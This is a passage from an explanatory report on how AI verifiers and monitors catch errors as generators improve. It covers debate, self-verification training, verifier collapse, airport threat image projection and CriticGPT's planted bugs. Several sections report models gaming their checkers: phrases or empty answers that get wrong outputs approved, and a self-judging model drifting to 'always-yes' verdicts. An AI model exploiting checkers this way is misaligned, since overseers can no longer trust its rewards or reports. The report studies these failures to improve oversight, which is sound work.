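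Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that both caught fewer errors as generators became stronger, and that the difference between them shrank. On the reasoning problems, both caught fewer than half of the errors made by Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of three generators, and the smaller verifier caught slightly more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o still did slightly better overall because it accepted more of the right answers.

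On hard problems, a verifier's skill at solving them made surprisingly little difference to how well it judged answers. Among problems with an average pass rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as verifiers. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were more clearly better verifiers.

A stronger verifier can still improve a weaker generator's accuracy while using fewer tokens (word fragments) than it would need to answer the problems itself. On the 181 mathematics problems mentioned earlier, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time, and filtering its answers with GPT-4o raised this to 95.4%. Filtering removed about a quarter of the errors, but the result was hardly more accurate than the 95.2% that GPT-4o achieved alone. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem for checking, compared with 482 for answering. This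 method can't be used on the most capable model, since no stronger model exists to check it.

### Verifiers from another family

A verifier of similar strength from another family seems a better option for the strongest models. Lu and colleagues found that models trained to reason gained most from checking other families' answers, less from checking answers from their own family, and least from checking their own answers. Reasoning training widened the difference because it made the Qwen models worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those of other families.

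These averages probably exaggerate the benefit of switching families. When a strong model checks its own answers, all the errors come from a strong generator. When it checks answers from other families, many of the generators are weaker, so their errors are easier to catch and there is more accuracy to gain. A fairer test would give the same answers to two equally capable verifiers, one related to the generator and one not. Lu and colleagues' results on similar solutions agree with their averages, but those results don't control for the generator's strength either.

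Jain's results suggest that using a verifier from a different model family isn't enough if the verifier is weaker. A stronger verifier from the other family chose a right answer on three more of the 86 problems than self-selection did (3.5 percentage points), while a weaker one did so on two fewer (2.3 points). Differences this small could easily be chance, but they agree with the table from Song and colleagues, where the weakest verifier did the most harm to the strongest generator.

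The verifier's model family also matters less when checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions that require recalling facts. A verifier from another family may know different facts, but it doesn't help with facts that neither model knows.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*Debate* is meant for cases where every available judge is weaker than the model it must check. Two strong models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, which can be a person or another model, picks one. The hope is that each debater will point out the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the criticism rather than find the errors alone. In the prime-number example, a debater arguing for 26/36 could point out that both people might pick 2.

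In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges who have less information than the debaters. The debaters could read a long story and argued over which of two answers to a question about it was right. Without access to the story, model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when there was no debate.

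These are large gains, but the judges started with almost no information. Much of the benefit could come from the debaters telling them what the story contains, including quotations they could trust. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers, by contrast, could see the whole solution and still missed the mistake in it.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics. Debate consistently beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

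Debate also depends on a debater finding the error. If both debaters are copies of the generator, they may share the blind spot that produced the wrong answer. Assigning one to argue against the answer forces it to look for a flaw, but that debater will also object when the answer is right. A weak judge then has to tell real flaws from invented ones, which is easy for a forgotten pair of twos but much harder for a subtle step in a long proof.

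## Self-verifiers trained while the model improves

The verifiers in the last section had finished training before they were given the answers they judged. Developers can instead train a model to check its own answers while it is still learning to solve the problems. Its checking may then improve along with its problem-solving, but it learns to check from its own mistakes, and it makes fewer of them as it improves.

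### The training loop

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and labels it right or wrong.
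3. The researchers select 128 of the 1,024 answers, half of them right and half wrong, from many different problems.
4. The model reads each selected answer and judges it eight times.
5. Each judgement that agrees with the label earns a reward, and the model's weights change to make such judgements more likely.

The third step is there because most labels are "wrong" early in training and "correct" later. In one version of the method, these rounds alternate with ordinary training on solving problems, so the model's failure rate falls while it learns to check its own answers.

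Training a model only to solve problems is not a reliable way to make it a better checker. The table shows how accurately three sizes of Qwen2.5 judged solutions written by another model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. For the 7B model, average accuracy on six sets of problems was 38.4% after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 40.3%.

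### When approving everything pays

Without the balancing in the third step, a verifier can earn more by approving every answer than by trying to tell right from wrong. If each correct verdict earns 1 and each mistaken one earns 0, the average rewards are

approving everything: 1 − π

telling answers apart: (1 − π)(1 − f) + πc

A verifier that approves every answer is right about all the sound ones and wrong about all the failures. Compared with it, a verifier that flags some answers loses (1 − π)f in reward through false alarms and gains πc by catching failures, where π is the share of answers that fail, f is the share of sound answers flagged, and c is the share of failures caught. Approving everything therefore earns more reward exactly when false alarms outnumber caught failures, that is, when the second verifier's precision is below one half.

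The table shows this for a verifier that always catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of sound answers:

| Failure rate | Reward for rejecting everything | Reward for approving everything | Reward for telling answers apart | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.690 | 98% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.780 | 94% |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.888 | 79% |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 44% |
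| 1% | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.956 | 13% |

The verifier is equally skilled in every row, but it beats both always approving and always rejecting only while the failure rate is between about 6% and 71%. Below the lower limit, always approving does better. If the remaining errors also become harder to recognise, so that the verifier catches 20% of them instead of 60%, that limit rises to 17%.

At a failure rate of 5%, a verifier can do slightly better than approving everything. If it flagged only the most blatant errors, catching 20% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would score 0.955. But that is only half a percentage point more than it would score by approving everything, and training would have to find this cautious behaviour among many that score lower.

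### Why a collapsed verifier stops learning

Chen and colleagues, like many researchers in this area, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares the eight judgements of one answer with each other. Each judgement gets an *advantage*,

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

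If the verifier approves a wrong answer all eight times, every judgement earns 0 and so does the average, so every advantage is 0 and the verifier learns nothing from its mistake. It also learns nothing from eight correct approvals of a right answer, because those rewards are also identical. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in the checkers used for reinforcement learning, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

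A single rejection of a wrong answer would be enough to restart learning, because it would have an advantage of about 2.6, against −0.4 for each of the seven approvals. But if the verifier rejects wrong answers only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight verdicts on a wrong answer contain at least one rejection. A batch of 128 answers with a 5% failure rate has about six wrong answers, so a group with a rejection appears in roughly every other batch. A balanced batch has 64 wrong answers and about five such groups.

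Imbalanced data also pushes a verifier towards approval before it has collapsed. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, derive that the size of a GRPO update grows with the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct verdict. For the verifier in the table, this standard deviation is 0.20 on sound answers and 0.49 on failures. At a failure rate of 5%, sound answers are 19 times as common as failures, so their total push towards leniency is about 7.6 times as strong as the failures' push towards strictness. On balanced data, the failures' push is 2.5 times as strong as that of the sound answers, because the verifier's verdicts on failures vary more.

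### Collapse on lopsided data

The clearest recorded collapse was towards rejecting solutions rather than accepting them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier to write a critique of a solution and end with "True" or "False". When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly learned to answer "False" to nearly everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

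This is the early-training case, when most answers are wrong. By the reward comparison, the verifier should likewise collapse into approval once most answers are right. This may happen more easily, because language models already tend to accept answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model verifier accepted 34% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16% of right ones. Still, a collapse into approval caused purely by the rarity of failures is a prediction, though a well-motivated one.

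Pan and colleagues also saw a verifier collapse into rejecting answers, in a setting with no answer key. Their model answers each problem 32 times and takes the most common answer as probably right. It then acts as the verifier and checks several of the solutions that led to this answer. If most checks reject them, the problem is left out of that round of training. For the remaining problems, the verifier trains on equal numbers of judgements about the most common answer, which it should accept, and the rarest, which it should reject.

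On Llama-3.2-3B, a baseline without balancing ended up rejecting almost every answer, right or wrong, and the model's accuracy after revising its rejected answers dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. However, the baseline also used a different algorithm, PPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from balancing. Chen and colleagues balanced all their batches and don't report results without balancing. The before-and-after comparison by Yang and colleagues is therefore the most direct evidence for balancing, although it shows only how the verdicts shifted and not how accurate each verifier became.

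Pan and colleagues found that balancing made the verifier better at detecting errors, not just stricter. On Qwen3-1.7B, its catch rate rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. By contrast, extra weight on errors just made the ImageNet failure predictor stricter.

But failures never became rare in that experiment. About 75% of the answers the verifier let through were right at the start, and 88% at the end. Together with the catch and false-alarm rates, this implies that the share of wrong answers before filtering fell only from about 29% to 21%.

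### Telling wrong answers from hard problems

A verifier trained on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can still fail to learn to check solutions. If half of the problems are so easy that the model always solves them and the other half so hard that it never does, the verifier can earn the full reward by judging how hard each problem is, without reading the solution.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) guarded against this by sampling 16 solutions to each problem and excluding problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. Their verifier's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. A version trained without the filter was less accurate, and the gap widened as training continued. The two versions differed only in the choice of problems, so this is stronger evidence than the comparison in CoVerRL. It supports training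 on problems that have both right and wrong solutions, but it doesn't show that the numbers of right and wrong solutions should be equal overall.

As the model improves, the filter discards more problems, so finding each usable one takes more compute. If the model fails 5% of the time on every problem, all 16 solutions will be right for 44% of problems, and those problems will drop out. At a failure rate of 1%, 85% drop out, and at 0.1%, 98% do. Real failures cluster on certain problems, so even more problems would drop out, but the few that remained would contain several errors each.

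Chen and colleagues deal with the shortcut only partly. They discard problems with only wrong answers but don't mention discarding those with only right ones, so their verifier could still earn some reward by approving answers to easy problems. Pan and colleagues avoid the shortcut by taking the answer to accept and the answer to reject from the same problem. They use the rarest answer as the wrong one, which could have created a new shortcut if rare answers look odd, but picking one at random gave similar results.

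### Two ways a verifier decays during training

Most published error rates for verifiers were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers keep changing during training. Gupta and Joshi found only a few measurements of how this affects error rates. In one study, a fixed model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as training went on. In another, where the model's own majority vote decided the rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. For checkers that compare an answer with a known one, Gupta and Joshi call this kind of decline a hypothesis. Their main evidence is the fall in catch rate against stronger generators described in the last section, which was measured outside training.

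A verifier can lose accuracy either because the model improves, leaving fewer and subtler errors, or because the model learns to *exploit* it by producing wrong answers that it approves. The two are easy to confuse because approvals rise in both cases. For example, the verifier from the table approves 79% of answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, and 93% if the model improves to 95% accuracy. If the model learns to use a phrase that gets almost any answer approved, approvals can rise just as high while the model's accuracy falls sharply.

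Gupta and Joshi describe several such collapses. In one controlled experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model solved 0.6% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. In another study, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. In a third, half of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

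Balancing and harder problems are the wrong remedies here, because failures became extremely common in these runs and anyone could easily judge an empty answer. Training the judge on the exploits helps, and there are plenty of examples to train on. In the study with the empty answers, this training cut wrongful approvals from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a fresh search found new phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

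Models do not exploit every mistake a checker makes. Some widely used programming tests accept faulty programs, but in one study the reward such programs earned did not grow over 800 training steps.

Some cases could be either kind of decay. When a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. But real improvements also become scarcer as training continues, so mistaken credits could make up a growing share of new ones even if the judge's error rate stayed constant. A strong judge showed no such trend, which is compatible with both explanations because it makes fewer mistakes.

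The two kinds of decay also harm the model differently when the verifier's verdicts serve as the model's reward. If the verifier's mistakes are random, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to c − f, whatever the failure rate. This difference is 0.56 for the verifier in the table and zero for one that approves everything, so the model learns nothing from the latter. An exploited verifier trains the model to fail. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a separate, trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

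### A model that sets its own reward

In Chen and colleagues' loop, a program supplies the labels, so the model gains nothing by being lenient with itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions using its own verdicts as the reward. Each prompt comes with a checklist of requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points", "mentions Paris" and "doesn't use the word *travel*", and the reward depends on how many the model judges that its response meets. Since the same weights write and check the responses, the reward rises if the responses improve or the checks become more lenient.

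Without safeguards, the model took the second route. After 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can mark, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*. The failure rate on the test rose from 26% to 45%, so a shortage of failures can't explain this collapse, although it might cause a similar one. Balancing the labels wouldn't have fixed it, because the incentive for leniency came from the reward for the responses.

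The training method includes three safeguards. First, the model also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels. Second, it trains as a verifier on its own recent responses, which are labelled by repeated votes, excluding items on which the votes are close. Third, a penalty lowers the share of "yes" votes on checklist items in responses that failed at least one item.

| Version, after 100 training steps | IFEval score |
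|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three votes per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes per item instead of three | 77.0% |

The gains are modest, and 100 steps are too few to show whether the safeguards would still work at step 400, where Dash and colleagues measured the collapse. An outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, worked much better, with a score of 82.4% after 200 steps. With a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score was 73.8%, so freezing the self-verifier prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing useful from it.

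The penalty on approvals applies only to responses in which the verifier itself has found at least one failed item, which is a weakness if failures are rare. If the verifier comes to approve every item, the penalty no longer applies, so it may prevent that collapse but can't reverse it. It can also discourage correct approvals, because a response that misses one item may meet all the others. This may be why the strong penalty did worse than the weak one.

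### Old failures and harder problems

A model that rarely fails may not produce enough wrong answers to balance its training batches. The loop described above produces 1,024 answers per round and needs 64 wrong ones, so it can't fill its batches once the failure rate falls below about 6%. At 1%, there would be only about ten wrong answers. Developers can make up the shortfall by replaying failures from earlier in training, giving the model harder problems, or creating errors on purpose, which the next section covers.

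Failures from earlier in training already have labels, so reusing them takes little extra work. Yang and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions collected throughout the solver's training, so its data included mistakes from weaker versions of the solver as well as the final one. Using the verifier to weight the votes among 16 answers raised the 1.5B solver's overall accuracy from 55.7% with a plain majority vote to 58.2%. The 7B solver gained less, rising from 61.8% to 63.0%.

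Testing a verifier only on replayed failures is risky because old failures are cruder than current ones. In the last section's example, the catch rate fell from 78% to 42% as the model's errors became subtler, so such a test could make the verifier look almost twice as good as it is.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Verifine*, describe a similar problem with a model that drives a car and explains its decisions. A judge scored the explanations, and its scores served as the reward. After the first round, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the cases selected for that round, but at only 0.07 on harder cases from an improved version of the driving model. After people and an AI agent revised the scoring rules together, the correlation on the harder cases rose to 0.74.

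The drop to 0.07 probably exaggerates the decay, because the researchers looked for cases on which the judge was uncertain or inconsistent. But the later correlation of 0.74 shows that these cases weren't impossible to judge. The researchers also kept the old cases when they added new ones, so that revising the rules for new failures wouldn't make the judge worse at old ones. Replay seems best used this way, to supplement current failures.

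Harder problems provide real failures by the current model. For the reinforcement-learning stage, Yang and colleagues used only problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time. In *Verifine*, choosing training scenarios based on where the driving model failed rather than at random raised the final score from 64.0 to 67.7, with the same judge supplying the reward. That result concerns the driving model, not the judge's ability to find errors.

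Errors on hard problems may also differ from occasional errors on easy ones, and verifiers are less reliable on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A verifier trained mostly on hard problems could reject too many everyday answers, which would be harmful where nearly all of them are correct.

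### Learning from reference solutions

Another approach is to learn more from each failure, since a label of "wrong" doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use the fact that a model can often find a mistake when given a correct solution to compare with the faulty one. They use the same model as both a "teacher", which is given the problem, the attempt and the correct solution, and a "student", which is given only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a critique, and training shifts its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. A smaller part of the training rewards correct verdicts. After training, the student works without the correct solution.

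They tested this by letting a generator revise its answer up to 20 times in response to the verifier's criticism. On problems that Qwen3-8B solves sometimes, but less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped very little. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of answers, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be right.

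Part of the benefit comes from better criticism rather than better verdicts. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with the true labels, the trained verifier's criticism still raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points more than the untrained verifier's. They also tried the approach of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, in which a second model called a *meta-verifier* grades the verifier's criticism. This had little effect when they used GPT-5.2 in place of the original meta-verifier.

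Learning from a full critique should work well when failures are scarce, for the same reason that ConfidNet's graded target helped the image classifiers. Each error provides much more information than a single label, and the student gets a training signal even if all its verdicts are the same. But Wu and Raghunathan tested only hard problems, where wrong answers were common. Even a generator with extra training solved only 37% of the easier group on its first attempt. Nobody has shown that the method still works when 1% of answers are wrong.

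It also requires a correct solution to every training problem. Yang and colleagues used a similar idea to produce written critiques for their verifier to copy, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. Human readers still found mistakes in about a fifth to a quarter of the sampled critiques, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

### Correcting scores for the true failure rate

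A verifier trained on balanced batches learns that half of all answers are wrong. If it then gives a 95% chance that an answer is wrong, this is true only where half of the answers really are. To correct the score, convert it to odds and multiply by the odds of failure in actual use:

true odds = odds from balanced training × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a failure rate of 1%, the second factor is 1/99, so the true odds are 19 to 99, a chance of about 16%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

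| Score after balanced training | True chance at a 10% failure rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same and balancing doesn't reduce discriminative power. The threshold does have to change. At a failure rate of 1%, the verifier needs a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.5 to flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right.

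Many language-model verifiers give only a verdict, which can't be corrected in this way. Yang and colleagues' verifier writes 16 critiques of each answer and uses the share that approve as its score. This allows only 17 possible scores. When all 16 critiques reject an answer, an operator can't tell whether the chance of error is 95% or 99.9%. Critiques by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the share that approve isn't a probability. Converting it into one requires a labelled sample from actual use that contains enough failures.

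The formula also works only if the failures in the balanced batches resemble those that occur in use. If half of each batch consists of old, crude errors, the verifier will give subtle errors scores that are too low, and multiplying those scores by the true failure rate will lower them further.

Whether to correct for the balancing at all depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. At a failure rate of 1%, training on balanced batches treats a missed failure as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable for a verifier that guards payments and can ask the model to try again. It would be a poor choice if a person had to read every flagged answer. The verifier from the earlier table is right about 94% of the answers it flags in balanced batches, but at a 1% failure rate it would be wrong about seven of every eight.

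## Planted errors for baggage screeners and code critics

When a model makes too few mistakes to train its verifier on, developers can create some on purpose. Airports have long done the same for security staff by projecting pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. This makes sense because people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see.

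### What people miss when targets are rare

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search artificial baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers looking for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage missed about 20% of them when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

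Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test of airport screeners in which banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images and common in the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set.

Radiologists are more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rare, as they are in ordinary screening. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a later session where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

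How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. The study behind these figures, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of trials, so chance can't explain the gap. But the rare and common items were different objects, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

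### Sensitivity and decision criterion

A person can miss a target because it is hard to tell from its surroundings, or because the person requires a lot of evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, measures these two causes separately. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the evidence separates images with a target from images without one. The *decision criterion* is how much evidence a person requires before answering "yes". Sensitivity corresponds to a detector's discriminative power, and the criterion corresponds to its threshold.

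sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive criterion means a bias towards answering "nothing there".

In the following example, a screener's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% for two different reasons:

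| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

The evidence favours the stricter criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40–60% of images had a target with searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could be chance. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

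The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which is a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the others lacked the necessary data. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the prevalence effect as "largely, but not entirely" a shift in criterion.

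Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. However, mind wandering should also lower measured sensitivity. If the screener in the table answered "nothing there" on a quarter of the images without looking, the catch rate would fall to 60%, the false-alarm rate to 15%, and sensitivity from 1.7 to 1.3. The pooled studies show at most a small drop in sensitivity, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the main cause across all of them.

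Unlike the base-rate effect, a stricter criterion can improve precision. If 2% of bags contain a threat, the screener's precision rises from about 8% to 14% in the stricter row because false alarms drop from 196 to about 74 per 1,000 bags. But missed threats double from four to eight.

The shift also has a rational basis. A screener who treated a missed gun as no worse than an unnecessary search would make the fewest mistakes by flagging far fewer bags still, and would catch only about 7% of threats. Similarly, the verifier earns more reward by approving everything. But a missed gun is far worse than an unnecessary search.

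### Projecting threats into real luggage

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the airports' remedy. *Threat image projection* works as follows:

1. The system keeps a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other threats.
2. While a screener is working, it occasionally merges one of these pictures into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, matching the colours and density to the bag's contents.
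3. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and then learns whether the image contained a fictional threat.
4. The system records the share of fictional threats that each screener catches.

Planting images of threats in baggage scans makes threats more common on the screen than in passengers' luggage, and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose recorded catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

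There is little public evidence about how well the system works. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, its performance data are classified. They cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system early may differ in other ways, such as by training their screeners better.

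Published catch rates vary widely. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average of 88% at one European airport. At Orlando International Airport in June 2006, 501 of 830 officers failed the test, according to AviationPros' *Orlando Airport Security Fails to Detect Dangerous Items* (2006). These figures can't be compared directly, because a failure rate depends on the pass mark and a catch rate on which threats are in the library.

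### Short bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments help explain why planted targets work. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to weaken the prevalence effect, including slowing people's answers and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection of rare targets. That method inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a looser criterion would. In the test Hopkin describes, the screeners' improvement carried over to a fifth set of images, in which banned objects were rare again.

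Becker and colleagues compared a burst of images rich in targets with planted targets scattered through the whole task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. One group also saw a burst of 50 images, half with a T. Another saw 50 extra images scattered through the task, all with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra images, and the two methods worked about equally well.

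False alarms didn't rise noticeably, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign of better sensitivity. This is weak evidence because false alarms were already rare. In a later experiment, the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A looser criterion alone could produce that gain while raising a false-alarm rate of 1% to only 1.8%, a change that could easily go undetected in these experiments.

Eye tracking in the later experiment gives better evidence that something besides the criterion changed. People searched for a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. They looked first at letters that resembled this more common target, so they seem to have learned from the planted targets where to look. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly.

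Feedback helped, but even people who were never told which images contained planted targets got better at finding the more common kind. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making people expect targets more often. This also explains why feedback has the opposite effect in ordinary low-prevalence searches, where most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image in such searches made the criterion even stricter.

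Planting enough targets to change expectations may add a lot of work for reviewers. The scattered targets increased the share of images containing a target from 10% to 25%. If real failures are very rare, reaching 25% takes one planted failure for every three real cases, which gives reviewers a third more cases to check. A smaller share may be enough, but these experiments don't establish how small.

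Planting errors may also not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people check every case. Since the comparison was with double checking, planting could still help a reviewer who works alone.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI applied the same idea to a machine detector. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. It was meant to help the contractors whose ratings of ChatGPT's answers were used to train later models.

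They had plenty of code but too few useful errors. Many of ChatGPT's answers contained no serious bug, and contractors struggled to judge whether an obscure criticism was correct. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to plant bugs:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
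3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should mention.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that this model rates highly.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

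On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The smaller advantage may come partly from how the researchers chose these bugs, since a person had already caught every one, which favours human reviewers. Even so, training on planted bugs helped with natural ones. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds, at least according to GPT-4's ratings.

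The models also reported many more invented or trivial problems than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate "quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. The critic could catch more bugs by listing more possible problems, but it would also report more invented ones, the same tradeoff as in setting any detector's threshold.

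Another experiment gives an idea of the critic's precision when serious errors are uncommon. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of such answers.

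If 6% is taken as the failure rate, a report from CriticGPT multiplied the odds of a serious problem by about five, but three out of four reports still didn't reveal one. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the same fivefold increase would mean that only about 3% of reports revealed a serious problem. The true increase may also be smaller, because a persuasive critique can convince a contractor that a good answer is bad.

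CriticGPT is now dated. It was built on GPT-4, a far weaker programmer than today's models, and mostly read short pieces of code. Later critics have often learned from errors that models make naturally, as the verifiers of Yang and colleagues and of Wu and Raghunathan did. Both methods need problems with known answers, but planting errors also works without an answer key, because whoever plants an error knows where it is.

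McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the errors, which would be cheaper and might produce more natural mistakes. Developers already use synthetic transcripts to test agent monitors, as the next section describes.

### Signs that an error was planted

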